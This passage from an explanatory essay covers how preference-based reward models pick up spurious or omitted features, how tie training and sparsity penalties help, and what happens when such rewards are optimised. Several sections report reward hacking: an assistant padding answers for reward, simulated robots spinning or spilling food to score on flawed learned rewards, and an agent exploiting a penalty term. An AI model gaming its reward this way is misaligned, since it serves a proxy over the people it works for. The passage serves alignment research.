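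The assistant example is one of these exceptions. On average, winning answers have 0.56 units more correctness and 0.51 more bullet points than losing ones. Each unit of correctness predicts 0.9 bullet points, and 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.51, so correctness accounts for the winners' extra bullet points. Mean bias adds about 5.3 to the weight on bullet points and leakage subtracts the same amount, so the total is zero.

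This cancellation always occurs when choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula on features the model contains. When reward gaps are small, an answer whose reward is higher by g wins with probability 1/2 + g/4. Averaging over pairs gives μ = ½ Σ × (true weights), and substituting this into the formula for w gives the true weights, including the zero. A μ picked at random would almost never produce this cancellation.

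The favourable case also holds here despite the straight-line approximation. The assistant's reward gaps are too large for the approximation to be accurate, so the formula gives weights of 1.29, −0.32 and 0 instead of 2, −0.5 and 0. Moya and colleagues correct for this by dividing 1/4 by the average slope of the logistic curve, which is 0.161 in the assistant example, and multiplying the weights by the result. This restores the original weights.

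The favourable case therefore depends on the labels following the logistic formula on the model's own features. The theorem also allows labels that don't, and for those the spurious weight usually doesn't vanish. Requiring correct labels doesn't rule them out, because a label can correctly mark the better answer even when the model lacks an accurate measure of what makes it better.

### How the favourable case breaks

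Correctness is hard to measure, so suppose the engineers use an automatic checker whose score equals true correctness plus random error with variance 0.25. The score still correlates 0.89 with correctness. Suppose also, as in the last section, that the person reports how much better one answer is, so that the engineers can use linear regression. With unlimited data, they get:

| Model | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Weight on bullet points |
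| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact correctness | 2 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Checker's score | 0.83 | −0.36 | 0.99 |
| Checker's score, bullet points left out | 1.50 | −0.25 | – |

Bullet points now get more weight than correctness because they contain information about true correctness that the checker's score lacks. The person hasn't changed, and none of the reports are wrong. The model is missing a relevant feature, exact correctness, and gives some of its weight to a spurious one. This is a milder form of the omission in the last section, and engineers could easily overlook it because their list includes something called correctness.

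The same can happen if raters have a slight habit of picking the answer with more bullet points. If winners had 0.05 more bullet points than their other features predict, the small-gap formula would give a weight of 2 × 0.05 / 0.19 = 0.53. Without the correlation, the weight would be 0.1. Correlation magnifies this error by the same factor of 5.3 as the random error, but collecting more pairs shrinks only the random error.

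To call the feature irrelevant in this case, we have to distinguish what the person wants from what sways their choice. Moya and colleagues are inconsistent about this. They assume that spurious features don't change preferences, but in some of their linear simulations the labels depend directly on those features. A model that recovers the weights on those features has fitted its data correctly, even if engineers don't want it to use them.

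Stopping training early also leaves weight on spurious features. If all weights start at zero, the first step moves them in proportion to μ, so bullet points get 90% as much weight as correctness. Later steps remove the weight on bullet points slowly, because answers rarely differ in bullet points without also differing in correctness. In the linear version of the example, training takes about 20 times longer to separate the two features than to learn that they together predict the winner.

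A fixed penalty on the sum of squared weights has a similar effect, because spreading a weight over two correlated features makes the sum of squares smaller. In the linear regression with exact correctness, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 gives weights of 1.40, −0.36 and 0.43, even with unlimited data. The KL penalty doesn't have this effect in the log-linear form of DPO, but engineers often add a squared penalty or stop training early.

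One of Moya and colleagues' simulations comes close to the favourable case. The features are correlated, and the simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula based only on the relevant ones. During training, the spurious weights rise, overshoot and then drift down. They finish above the values the authors' formulas predict, and the authors attribute this to reward gaps too large for the approximation. We would also expect the rise and fall if the weight on spurious features were a temporary by-product of training.

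In another simulation, which is harder to interpret, accuracy on pairs with reversed correlations stayed slightly below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. According to the listed settings, the labels followed a logistic formula that used only the relevant features. If the model received those same features, a fully converged fit should have put almost no weight on the spurious ones and done equally well on reversed pairs. The listed settings don't explain the low accuracy, so this simulation is weak evidence that errors persist when the labels are correct and the feature list is complete.

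The theorem still matters in practice because nobody has a complete, exact list of what makes an answer good. It shows that whether irrelevant features are harmless depends on the quality of the relevant ones.

### When spurious weight does harm

A spurious weight is harmless while the feature keeps its relationship with quality. Moya and colleagues derive an approximation for what happens when that relationship changes but the average differences in the relevant features stay the same. For small reward gaps, the average log-probability of the correct choice changes by half the spurious weight times the change in how much more of the feature better answers have, on average, than worse ones. Suppose the weight on bullet points is 0.4, and better answers go from averaging half a unit more on this feature than worse ones to averaging half a unit less. The average log-probability then falls by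 about 0.2. For comparison, random guessing gives an average of −0.69.

They split the total shortfall on new pairs into an estimation error and a shift error. Their bound on the estimation error grows with the number of features and shrinks with the number of pairs, as in the favourable case. The shift error is the gap between the best weights for the training pairs and the best weights for the new ones, and more training pairs of the same kind don't reduce it.

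An irrelevant feature can cause errors even if its correlation with quality disappears rather than reverses. If bullet points stop correlating with quality, their average contribution to the score is zero, but they still add noise, which can make the model score the worse of two similar responses higher.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data as a remedy. They take two options that are equally good but differ in spurious features, pick a winner at random, and add the result as an ordinary preference pair. Engineers can also use two-way labels, adding the pair twice with each option winning once. Neither version requires changing the training objective.

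Random labels push spurious weights towards zero. Suppose the weight on bullet points is 1, and two equally good answers differ by one unit of bullet points. The model gives the answer with more bullet points a 73% chance of winning. If that answer wins, the weight rises in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to the other result. If it loses, the weight falls in proportion to 0.73. Because the label is random, both results are equally likely, so the weight falls on average. The average change is zero only when the weight is zero and the model gives each answer a 50% chance.

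Because the answers are equally correct, comparing them does not directly change the weight on correctness. It does so indirectly, because the weight on bullet points had included some of the effect of correctness. When that weight falls, the weight on correctness rises to account for the effect.

We can see both changes in the example with the imperfect checker. To create ties, the engineers take an answer and reformat it with more or fewer bullet points, keeping its content and length the same, so the checker's score stays the same too. If 30% of the training pairs are ties, the linear regression gives:

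| Training data | Weight on checker's score | Weight on length | Weight on bullet points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ties | 0.83 | −0.36 | 0.99 |
| 30% ties, bullet points vary as much as in ordinary pairs | 1.20 | −0.30 | 0.44 |
| 30% ties, bullet points have five times the variance | 1.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
| Bullet points left out of the model | 1.50 | −0.25 | – |

Ties move the weights towards those of a model without the bullet-point feature. They don't correct the checker's errors, so the weight on correctness approaches 1.50 instead of 2. If engineers know that bullet points are irrelevant and can delete them from a list of features, deletion is simpler and more thorough. Tie training is more useful when the features are hidden inside a neural network, or when nobody knows which are spurious. Varied ties can reduce the weight on a feature that no one has identified, if that feature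 differs within some of the pairs.

Moya and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the effect. Let a be the share of ordinary pairs, S the variance of each spurious feature difference in those pairs, and T its variance in the ties. The overall size of the spurious weights falls to at most this fraction of its original value:

aS / (aS + (1 − a)T)

With 30% ties and T five times S, the fraction is 0.32. The formula assumes that the spurious features all have the same variance and are uncorrelated. Another assumption is that adding ties doesn't strengthen whatever puts weight on spurious features to begin with. This can be proved when winners have a surplus of a single spurious feature that is unrelated to the relevant ones, but for correlated features the theorem assumes it.

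In linear simulations with five relevant and five spurious features, the measured reductions matched the formula. Ties also brought the relevant weights closer to those of a model trained without spurious features, reducing the distance by about 80% at the largest share of ties.

### Experiments with neural networks and a language model

Moya and colleagues next tested a small neural network that didn't receive the features separately. They gave each simulated option a hidden quality and created the relevant inputs by adding noise to it. The spurious inputs also correlated with quality. A second network, with fixed random weights, mixed all the inputs together before passing them to the first.

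The authors then reversed the correlation between the spurious features and quality, and measured how often the trained network picked the better option. Accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was largely following the spurious features. When ties made up 25% of the training data, accuracy rose to about 70%, with no loss on pairs like those in training. The benefit was small with few training pairs and grew as random error declined.

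The relevant inputs were noisy measurements of quality, so the spurious ones could add real information about which option was better, as bullet points do for the engineers with the imperfect checker. Even an ideal predictor would have used them to predict the training labels. The experiment shows that more data doesn't make the spurious features less useful for this, but it doesn't test whether the model would still give them weight if the relevant features were complete and exact.

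For the language-model test, Moya and colleagues generated descriptions of pairs of hotels and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to recommend the better one. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including building age, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on quality. In the training data, however, they set these details according to quality, so better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies.

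For the ties, they paired hotels of nearly equal quality and gave one the most favourable spurious details and the other the least favourable, assigning both the details and the winner at random. They call these informative ties. The results were:

| Training | Spurious details as in training | Spurious details unrelated to quality | Spurious details reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
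| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Without ties, the model still picked the better hotel more than half the time in the reversed test, so it had learned something about the relevant details. Adding ties raised its accuracy in that test by over 20 percentage points without lowering its accuracy on familiar pairs.

The tie-trained model did better with reversed details than with unrelated ones, probably because hotels of similar quality also had similar spurious details in the reversed test. Any small weight the model still gave those details would then have little effect on close comparisons. When the details were unrelated to quality, two hotels of similar quality could differ greatly in them, and the same small weight could change the answer.

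These tests are artificial, and the researchers knew which features were spurious because they had made them so. They acknowledge that researchers usually don't have this control with real preference data, and that testing on natural data is an important next step.

### Where the ties come from

Equally good answers that differ in the right ways are hard to find, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building such ties on a large scale is an unsolved problem. They suggest different methods depending on what engineers know. If engineers know the spurious feature, they can edit it directly, as in the hotel example. If they only suspect certain features, such as wordiness, style and formatting, they can rewrite answers to vary those features while preserving the content. If they don't suspect any particular feature, they can pair material from different prompts, which may vary many spurious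 features at once.

An earlier method, RRM, also adds neutral pairs to the training data. It uses soft labels, which record a tie as partly a win for each side, while tie training picks a winner at random. When the soft label is half and half, the average gradient is the same for both methods.

The reply to the objection also relies on near-ties. In a linear simulation, Moya and colleagues let the options in each tie differ slightly in the relevant features. These differences had a variance of 0.1, compared with 5 for differences in the spurious features, and the ties still worked almost as predicted. However, random labels on pairs that aren't quite equal also pull the relevant weights slightly towards zero.

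The harm is much larger if someone calls two answers equal without noticing a relevant difference. Suppose the engineers who have an exact measure of correctness create ties by padding answers with extra words, and treat the answers as equally good because the content is the same. The person mildly dislikes length, however, and random labels push the model's weight on length toward zero. If 30% of the pairs are false ties, and length varies in them as much as in ordinary pairs, the linear regression moves the weight on length from −0.50 to −0.32. If the variance of length is five times as large in the false ties, the weight becomes −0.13, so the model loses most of the person's dislike of length. The weight on correctness also falls, from 2 to 1.81, because correct answers tend to be long and the model attributes some of the dislike of length to correctness.

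Training a reward model to ignore length when people care about it effectively omits a relevant feature, even though the engineers never removed length from the model. Editing a feature doesn't show that people are indifferent to it. Cross-prompt pairs are even riskier because the two options differ in so many ways.

An inexpensive safeguard is to show people some of the supposed ties before assigning random labels. In the padding example, raters would pick the longer answer only 38% of the time when it is one unit longer, and about 130 comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish that from an even split. An even split doesn't prove that the answers are equally good, though, because half the raters may strongly prefer one answer and half the other, or all of them may miss the same error. If raters can't tell a confidently stated mistake from a correct answer, they will call the two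 equal, and training on that tie will teach the model to score them equally.

### Choosing which ties to use

Even genuine ties aren't equally useful, because training on a tie changes nothing on average if the model already gives both options the same reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ask which ties to choose from a large pool when only a few can be used.

One measure of a reward model's reliance on spurious features is the average squared contribution of those features to the reward gap. A tie's influence is how much it would reduce this measure. That depends on how large a reward gap the current model gives the tie, and on whether the resulting update reduces the spurious weights overall once the other weights have adjusted. Some ties increase the reliance. When choosing a small number of ties, the best set is the one with the largest predicted reductions.

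Calculating influence exactly requires knowing the spurious features, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation for a large neural network. A simpler rule, which needs less computation, is to run the trained model on every tie and keep those with the largest reward gap in either direction. The expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to m × tanh(m/2), which increases with the size of the gap. This result assumes that the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variances and correlations as in the training data.

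In linear simulations, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, and 100 ties chosen by the cheap rule raised accuracy on reversed pairs as much as about 300 chosen at random. The authors then trained the same small Llama model on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the model had to prefer the safer of two answers, and the safer answer usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy on the reversed tests was:

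| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest reward gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, the rule that takes less computation did about as well as estimated influence, and on emojis it did better. Its advantage shrank as the number of selected ties approached the pool size, because every method then uses nearly the same ties.

*Selective Tie Learning* starts from a pool of ties and doesn't address how to build a reliable one. Moya and colleagues made their own pool by changing only the spurious details of an option, so false ties were unlikely. In a less carefully built pool, the rule of choosing the largest gaps could be risky. In the model that gives a weight of 0.83 to the checker's score and 0.99 to bullet points, a genuine tie whose answers differ by one unit of bullet points has a gap of 0.99. If the answer with more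 bullet points also scores one unit higher on correctness, the pair isn't a tie, but its gap is 1.82 and the rule would choose it first. Engineers who use the rule should therefore check the selected ties most carefully, because a large reward gap can mean either that the model relies on a spurious feature or that one answer really is better.

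## What each mistake costs when the reward is optimised

The engineers who omitted correctness have a reward model that gives length a weight of +0.35, because the longer answers in their data tended to be correct. The person dislikes length, so the weight has the wrong sign. The harm this does depends on how the engineers use the model to get better answers.

### Picking answers and changing them

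The mildest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes several answers to the same question and the engineers keep the one with the highest score. Here the longest answer scores highest. This calculation assumes that the answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The length gap between two answers has variance 1, so the length of a single answer has variance 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. The largest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the longest of 16 answers is about 1.25 units longer than a typical one. It is also about 0.62 units more correct. The added correctness adds 1.25 to the answer's true value to the person and the extra length subtracts 0.62, so true value rises by about 0.62.

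A reward model that scores only length, with the true weight of −0.5, would pick the shortest answer and lose 0.62, so the wrong weight works better for choosing among ordinary answers.

If the assistant pads an answer by 3 units without changing its content, the learned reward rises by 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 and the true value falls by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The engineers would have to pick the longest of roughly 50,000 ordinary answers to get the same rise in learned reward by selection. If length and correctness were still related in the same way at that length, that answer's true value would be 1.5 higher than a typical answer's.

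Even the model that counts only bullet points selects answers well, although adding bullet points to an answer doesn't help the person. Picking the best of 16 answers with it raises true value by about 1.97, compared with 2.25 for a perfect reward model.

Reinforcement learning makes the better ordinary answers more frequent and also finds answers that the original model would almost never have written. We therefore expect held-out accuracy to predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, where they trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting language model was 0.75 for best-of-n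 and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The errors came from flipped labels rather than a bad feature list, so this is only indirect evidence about padding.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy helped to identify poor reward models, but all the decent ones gave similar results after PPO. The exception was when the reward model and the language model started from different base models, in which case even a top-scoring reward model often failed to help.

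### A theorem about incomplete rewards

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises an incomplete reward as far as it can. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility, U, rises with each of them. The system maximises a proxy reward that includes only some of these attributes and rises with each of those.

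Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent limited resources as the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the list of attribute values and C increases with every attribute. Once the system reaches the limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum.

Their first result is that if the system settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower one of those attributes a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher on the proxy.

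"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the proxy contains only revenue and quality. As the system shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and quality, utility first rises from 16 to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, where diversity and well-being are zero. The proxy rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

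An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. The second theorem says when it must become one: for any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually leaves the person at or below it. This requires two conditions:

- For every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
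- At least one missing attribute can fall low enough. How low depends on u and on the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the compactness condition is necessary as well as sufficient for this guarantee. Diminishing returns can satisfy it. If utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, and the resources needed to increase an attribute by one unit never approach zero, the condition holds when the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as each attribute grows.

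A linear reward like the assistant's has no diminishing returns. Suppose the assistant can trade one unit of brevity for one unit of correctness, or the reverse, as often as it likes. If the proxy omits brevity, the assistant keeps giving up brevity for correctness, and the person gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 per unit indefinitely. The person loses 1.5 per unit if the proxy omits correctness, because the assistant then makes the opposite trade. The effect of an omission therefore depends on which feature is missing when the weights are constant. If returns diminish, even a minor attribute eventually becomes too scarce to sacrifice. Diminishing returns seem more realistic for most things people want. The assumption that nobody intervenes while the system pushes the proxy to its limit is harder to accept.

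Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. People can keep replacing the proxy with one that contains the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Alternatively, the system can keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value. If the proxy equals true utility at those values, any gain in the proxy is also a gain for the person.

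The theorem assumes that its proxies always rise with things people like, but a learned reward may not meet that condition. Padding an answer leaves its correctness unchanged but still harms the person, because omitting a feature gave length the wrong sign in the learned reward. A learned reward with a missing feature can therefore fail because optimisation lowers the missing feature to raise others, or because the remaining weights are wrong.

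*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the warning beyond missing attributes to very capable systems that maximise a fixed reward based only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which such a system does worse than one acting in complete ignorance, unless the reward carries an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives good results. The analysis assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises its reward exactly, which may be far from true of present systems.

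### Experiments with simulated robots

Tien and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic one of these failures in preference-based reward learning. Besides the reaching task, they tested a robot that feeds a person with a spoon and one that scratches an itch on a person's arm. They generated movements by adding random actions to those of a skilled robot. They then fitted a small neural network to preferences between these movements and trained a new robot on the learned reward for a million steps.

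| Task | Training pairs | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
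| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More data clearly helped with feeding but did little for the other two tasks. The largest dataset is less varied than it looks, because its 52,326 pairs are every possible pairing of 324 movements.

In a fourth task, which used a simulated running animal, the reward learned from the largest dataset correctly scored the skilled policy above the policy trained on that reward. The trained policy's failure came from the reinforcement learning, so poor behaviour alone doesn't prove that the reward is wrong.

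Tien and colleagues then varied the possible causes one at a time.

In the reaching task, performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractor features (irrelevant inputs) left in the reward model. The arm learned to spin because the learned reward rose slightly with the arm's angular velocity, which was weakly correlated with reward in the training data. The arm could spin far faster than it did in that data, so a small weight on angular velocity produced a huge learned reward.

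Removing distractors didn't help with feeding, because the main error there was in how the network used a relevant feature. The feature list was adequate. Most training movements approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth. As a result, the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

Larger reward networks didn't reliably produce better behaviour. In one comparison, the larger network's reward was closer to the true reward on the training movements but further from it on the movements that optimisation produced.

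Tien and colleagues tested label noise by simulating people who choose randomly according to the Bradley–Terry formula, give less weight to early events, skip pairs of bad movements, or make mistakes 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high, but behaviour became much worse. The Bradley–Terry noise mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. Combining noise with distractors was especially damaging.

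The partial observability experiment is the closest test of an omitted feature. The preferences in the feeding task depend partly on where the food goes. In this comparison, the robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had all the relevant features, but only 4.0% of the time when the relevant food information was hidden from the reward model. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing that information, so only the reward model needed it.

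In the scratching task, the reward model received the positions and forces that determine whether a scratch has occurred, but it failed to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a single feature indicating a successful scratch. A feature can therefore be missing in practice even when a network could compute it from its inputs.

Two remedies failed. Penalising the robot for leaving the range of the training data made things worse, because the robot learned to exploit the penalty too. Performance also remained poor after 50 rounds of collecting new preferences on the robot's latest movements and retraining.

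### What later experiments found

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to study the problem. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. In the training data, the agent usually stops at the goal, so calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

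The results depended heavily on chance. In one task with this glass, standard preference learning earned an average return of 8.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The spread was this wide because some runs learned the real goal and others learned to reward the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues' method, which chooses informative movements and asks for a full ranking of them with ties allowed, averaged 17.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, though they call the statistical evidence across tasks "not particularly strong".

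*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests a robot that has to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red. An ordinary reward model chose correctly in 98% of familiar pairs and 54% of pairs with the colours swapped. When the model worked from camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly following colour. Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the two baseline methods, as we would expect when size and colour always change together.

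Training on four image-based tasks at once, with the larger cube red in two and blue in the other two, raised accuracy on swapped pairs in the picking task from 17% to 53%. Adding a stated reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and training the model to base its preferences on it raised accuracy to 96%. The reasons and choices were synthetic, and real people's explanations will be less consistent. Still, the results qualify the earlier failures by showing that more comparisons can help if they break the misleading correlation or add new information about it.

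### Whether omission is always worse

Once someone optimises the reward, which mistake is worse depends on what the optimiser can change. Omitting a relevant feature can bias the weights permanently, but including an irrelevant one can still be the worse mistake.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a badly wrong reward that did little harm. An agent in a grid world had to reach a goal block, which disappeared from view when the agent covered it. The reward network had learned to give a high score whenever no goal block was visible. Agents trained on this reward did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, because the only way to hide the block was to reach it. The paper notes that the reward would fail completely if the world contained an object that removed goal blocks.

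Some spurious features are outside the agent's control. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) includes distractor signals that rise over time much as rewards do but depend only on how long the episode has lasted. If the reward is linear and episodes have a fixed length, a weight on such a signal adds the same expected amount to every course of action, so it can't change which one scores highest.

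The assistant example gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose the optimiser can shift an answer's features as long as the squares of the shifts add up to at most 1. The shifts that increase the reward most are then proportional to its weights. The spurious-feature cases use the model fitted with a squared penalty in the last section, which has weights of 1.40 on correctness, −0.36 on length and 0.43 on bullet points. When bullet points are 10 times as easy to change, shifting them by 10 units counts as much towards the limit as shifting another feature by one unit.

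| Reward model | What the optimiser can change | Change in true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True weights | All three features | +2.06 |
| Length omitted | Correctness only | +2.00 |
| Weight of 0.43 on bullet points | Correctness and length | +2.06 |
| Weight of 0.43 on bullet points | All three, equally easily | +1.98 |
| Weight of 0.43 on bullet points | All three, bullet points 10 times as easily | +0.66 |
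| Weight of 0.43 on bullet points | All three, bullet points 100 times as easily | +0.07 |
| Correctness omitted, length weighted +0.35 | Length only | −0.50 |

Omitting length does almost no harm if length stays fixed, and much less than putting a spurious weight on a feature the optimiser can easily change. But omitting a feature that stays fixed isn't always safe. In the last row, correctness is omitted and stays fixed, yet the result is the worst in the table because the omission reversed the sign of the weight on length.

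In the table, changing bullet points only wastes the optimiser's budget. The damage is greater if bullet points displace something the person values, and a spurious feature can then do the same kind of damage as an omitted one. In this model, adding one unit of bullet points raises the learned reward as long as correctness falls by less than 0.43 / 1.40 = 0.31 units. If correctness falls by 0.2 units, the learned reward rises by 0.15 while true value falls by 0.4, so optimising the learned reward favours adding more bullet points.

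Even a small spurious weight can do harm if the agent can collect the resulting reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a very valuable final goal and an intermediate step towards it. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward gives the intermediate step even a small value, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying at that step and never reaching the goal.

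Omitting a feature is therefore worse than including a spurious one when the omitted feature matters a lot and strongly affects the weights of the others, or when the optimiser can reduce it to gain reward from other features. Including a spurious feature is worse than omitting a minor one when the optimiser can easily change the spurious feature and the omitted one does not change. Chatbots are vulnerable to both mistakes because a language model can add words and bullet points far more easily than it can correct a wrong answer.

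## Choosing features with a sparsity penalty

Engineers who aren't sure which features matter can include every candidate and add a penalty that sets small weights to zero. This assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few candidates are relevant. In the assistant example, a mild penalty removes bullet points, but a stronger one also removes length, which is relevant.

### Shrinking weights and removing them

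Best-subset selection, or L0 selection, limits the number of features directly. The engineers choose a number k, fit a separate model to every possible set of k features, and keep the set whose model makes the recorded choices most probable. Choosing 5 features out of 100 this way takes about 75 million fits, so the method is impractical when there are many candidate features.

The L1 penalty, or lasso, replaces the number of features with the sum of the absolute weights. The fit minimises

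average of −log σ(w·d) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A computer can solve this quickly even with thousands of features.

The L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, λ, however small the weight is. If the preference pairs' average pull on a feature is weaker than λ when its weight is zero, the weight stays at zero. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights instead, and its pull fades as a weight shrinks, so it makes weights smaller but almost never sets one to exactly zero.

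The table shows both penalties in the linear-regression version of the assistant example, with exact correctness and unlimited data. The fit minimises half the mean squared error plus the penalty.

| Penalty | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Weight on bullet points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | −0.50 | 0 |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 1.80 | −0.30 | 0 |
| L1, λ = 0.2 | 1.60 | −0.10 | 0 |
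| L1, λ = 0.3 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, coefficient 0.1 | 1.40 | −0.36 | 0.43 |

L1 removes all the weight on bullet points, while ridge leaves some, as in the earlier example. But L1 also sets the weight on length to zero once λ reaches 0.25, although the true weight is −0.5. The penalty shrinks the weight on correctness, which then accounts for only part of the person's preference for correct answers. Because long answers tend to be correct, the weight on length rises to account for some of the rest, offsetting the person's dislike of length.

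A spike-and-slab prior is a Bayesian way to select features. It gives each weight some probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and otherwise spreads it over a wide range (the slab). Suppose the engineers think the weight on bullet points has a 50% chance of being zero, and use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for the slab. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of this weight is 0.18. An estimate of 0.1 would lower the probability that the weight is nonzero to about 17%, while an estimate of 0.5 would raise it to about 88%.

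This is more informative than a list of kept features because engineers can see which decisions were close. They can also give each feature its own prior, for example one based on a diagnosis of which features the data cover. The method is slower than L1 because each extra candidate feature doubles the number of possible feature sets.

### How many pairs sparsity can save

Yao and colleagues work out how much sparsity helps in theory. They measure error by taking the difference between the estimated and true reward gap for each pair in the dataset, squaring it, and averaging over the pairs. With d candidates, k relevant features and n pairs, the error scales as follows:

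| Method | Error scales as | Main condition on the features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible without sparsity | d/n | – |
| Best possible with sparsity, reached by L0 | (k/n) log(d/k) | No exact redundancy in any set of k to 2k features |
| L1 in general | √((k/n) log d) | None on correlations |
| L1 in favourable cases | (k/n) log d | No near-cancellation among features |

The results assume that the reward is linear in a fixed list of features, that the weights and feature differences are bounded, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. The proof that no method can do better than L0 also requires a minimum number of pairs, and k must be at most an eighth of the number of independent features.

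With 2,048 candidate features, 20 of them relevant, the bound's numerator falls from 2,048 without sparsity to about 93 for L0 and 152 for L1, ignoring constants. The constants are large, however. For reward gaps of at most 1, the paper's constants make the L1 bound about 1.2 million divided by n. A model that gives every answer the same reward has an error of at most 1, so the guarantee is useless until the engineers have more than a million pairs. The theorem describes how the error grows with the number of features, but engineers can't use it to decide how many pairs to collect.

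The condition for the faster L1 rate is also demanding, because it rules out large weights whose effects nearly cancel. The assistant example violates it. A weight of 1 on correctness and −1 on bullet points gives reward gaps with a variance of 0.2, which is a tenth of the sum of the squared weights, and the condition requires at least half. A weaker requirement would give the same rate with a larger constant, so strong correlations slow L1 down without making it useless. Yao and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 features, where L1 beat the unpenalised fit by the most when few features were relevant and there were few pairs.

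These theorems assume that every relevant feature is among the candidates. If the engineers can't record correctness, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 removes length, the only relevant candidate, and gives the spurious bullet-point feature a weight of 1.375.

### Tests on language models and simulated robots

Yao and colleagues tested an L1 penalty on reward models built from two small language models, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B. They applied it only to the weights in the final layer.

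When they trained the whole network on rm-static, a public set of about 76,000 preference pairs, the penalty raised test accuracy by 0.9% for both models, based on a smooth curve fitted to the results for 13 penalty strengths. At the strength with the best average accuracy, Pythia-70M gained 1.3 percentage points, from 60.5% to 61.8%. I trust the smaller figure more, because the best of 13 settings will look somewhat better than it is. It's also unclear how much the penalty narrowed the set of features, because a network that trains all its layers can avoid the penalty by enlarging the hidden numbers and shrinking the weights on them.

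In a second experiment, they froze the rest of Llama-3.2-1B and trained only the weights on its 2,048 hidden numbers, with λ = 0.5/√n. Accuracy rose by at least 3%. The share of weights that L1 kept on the two datasets was:

| Dataset | 800 pairs | 3,200 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rm-static | 4.5% | 7.5% |
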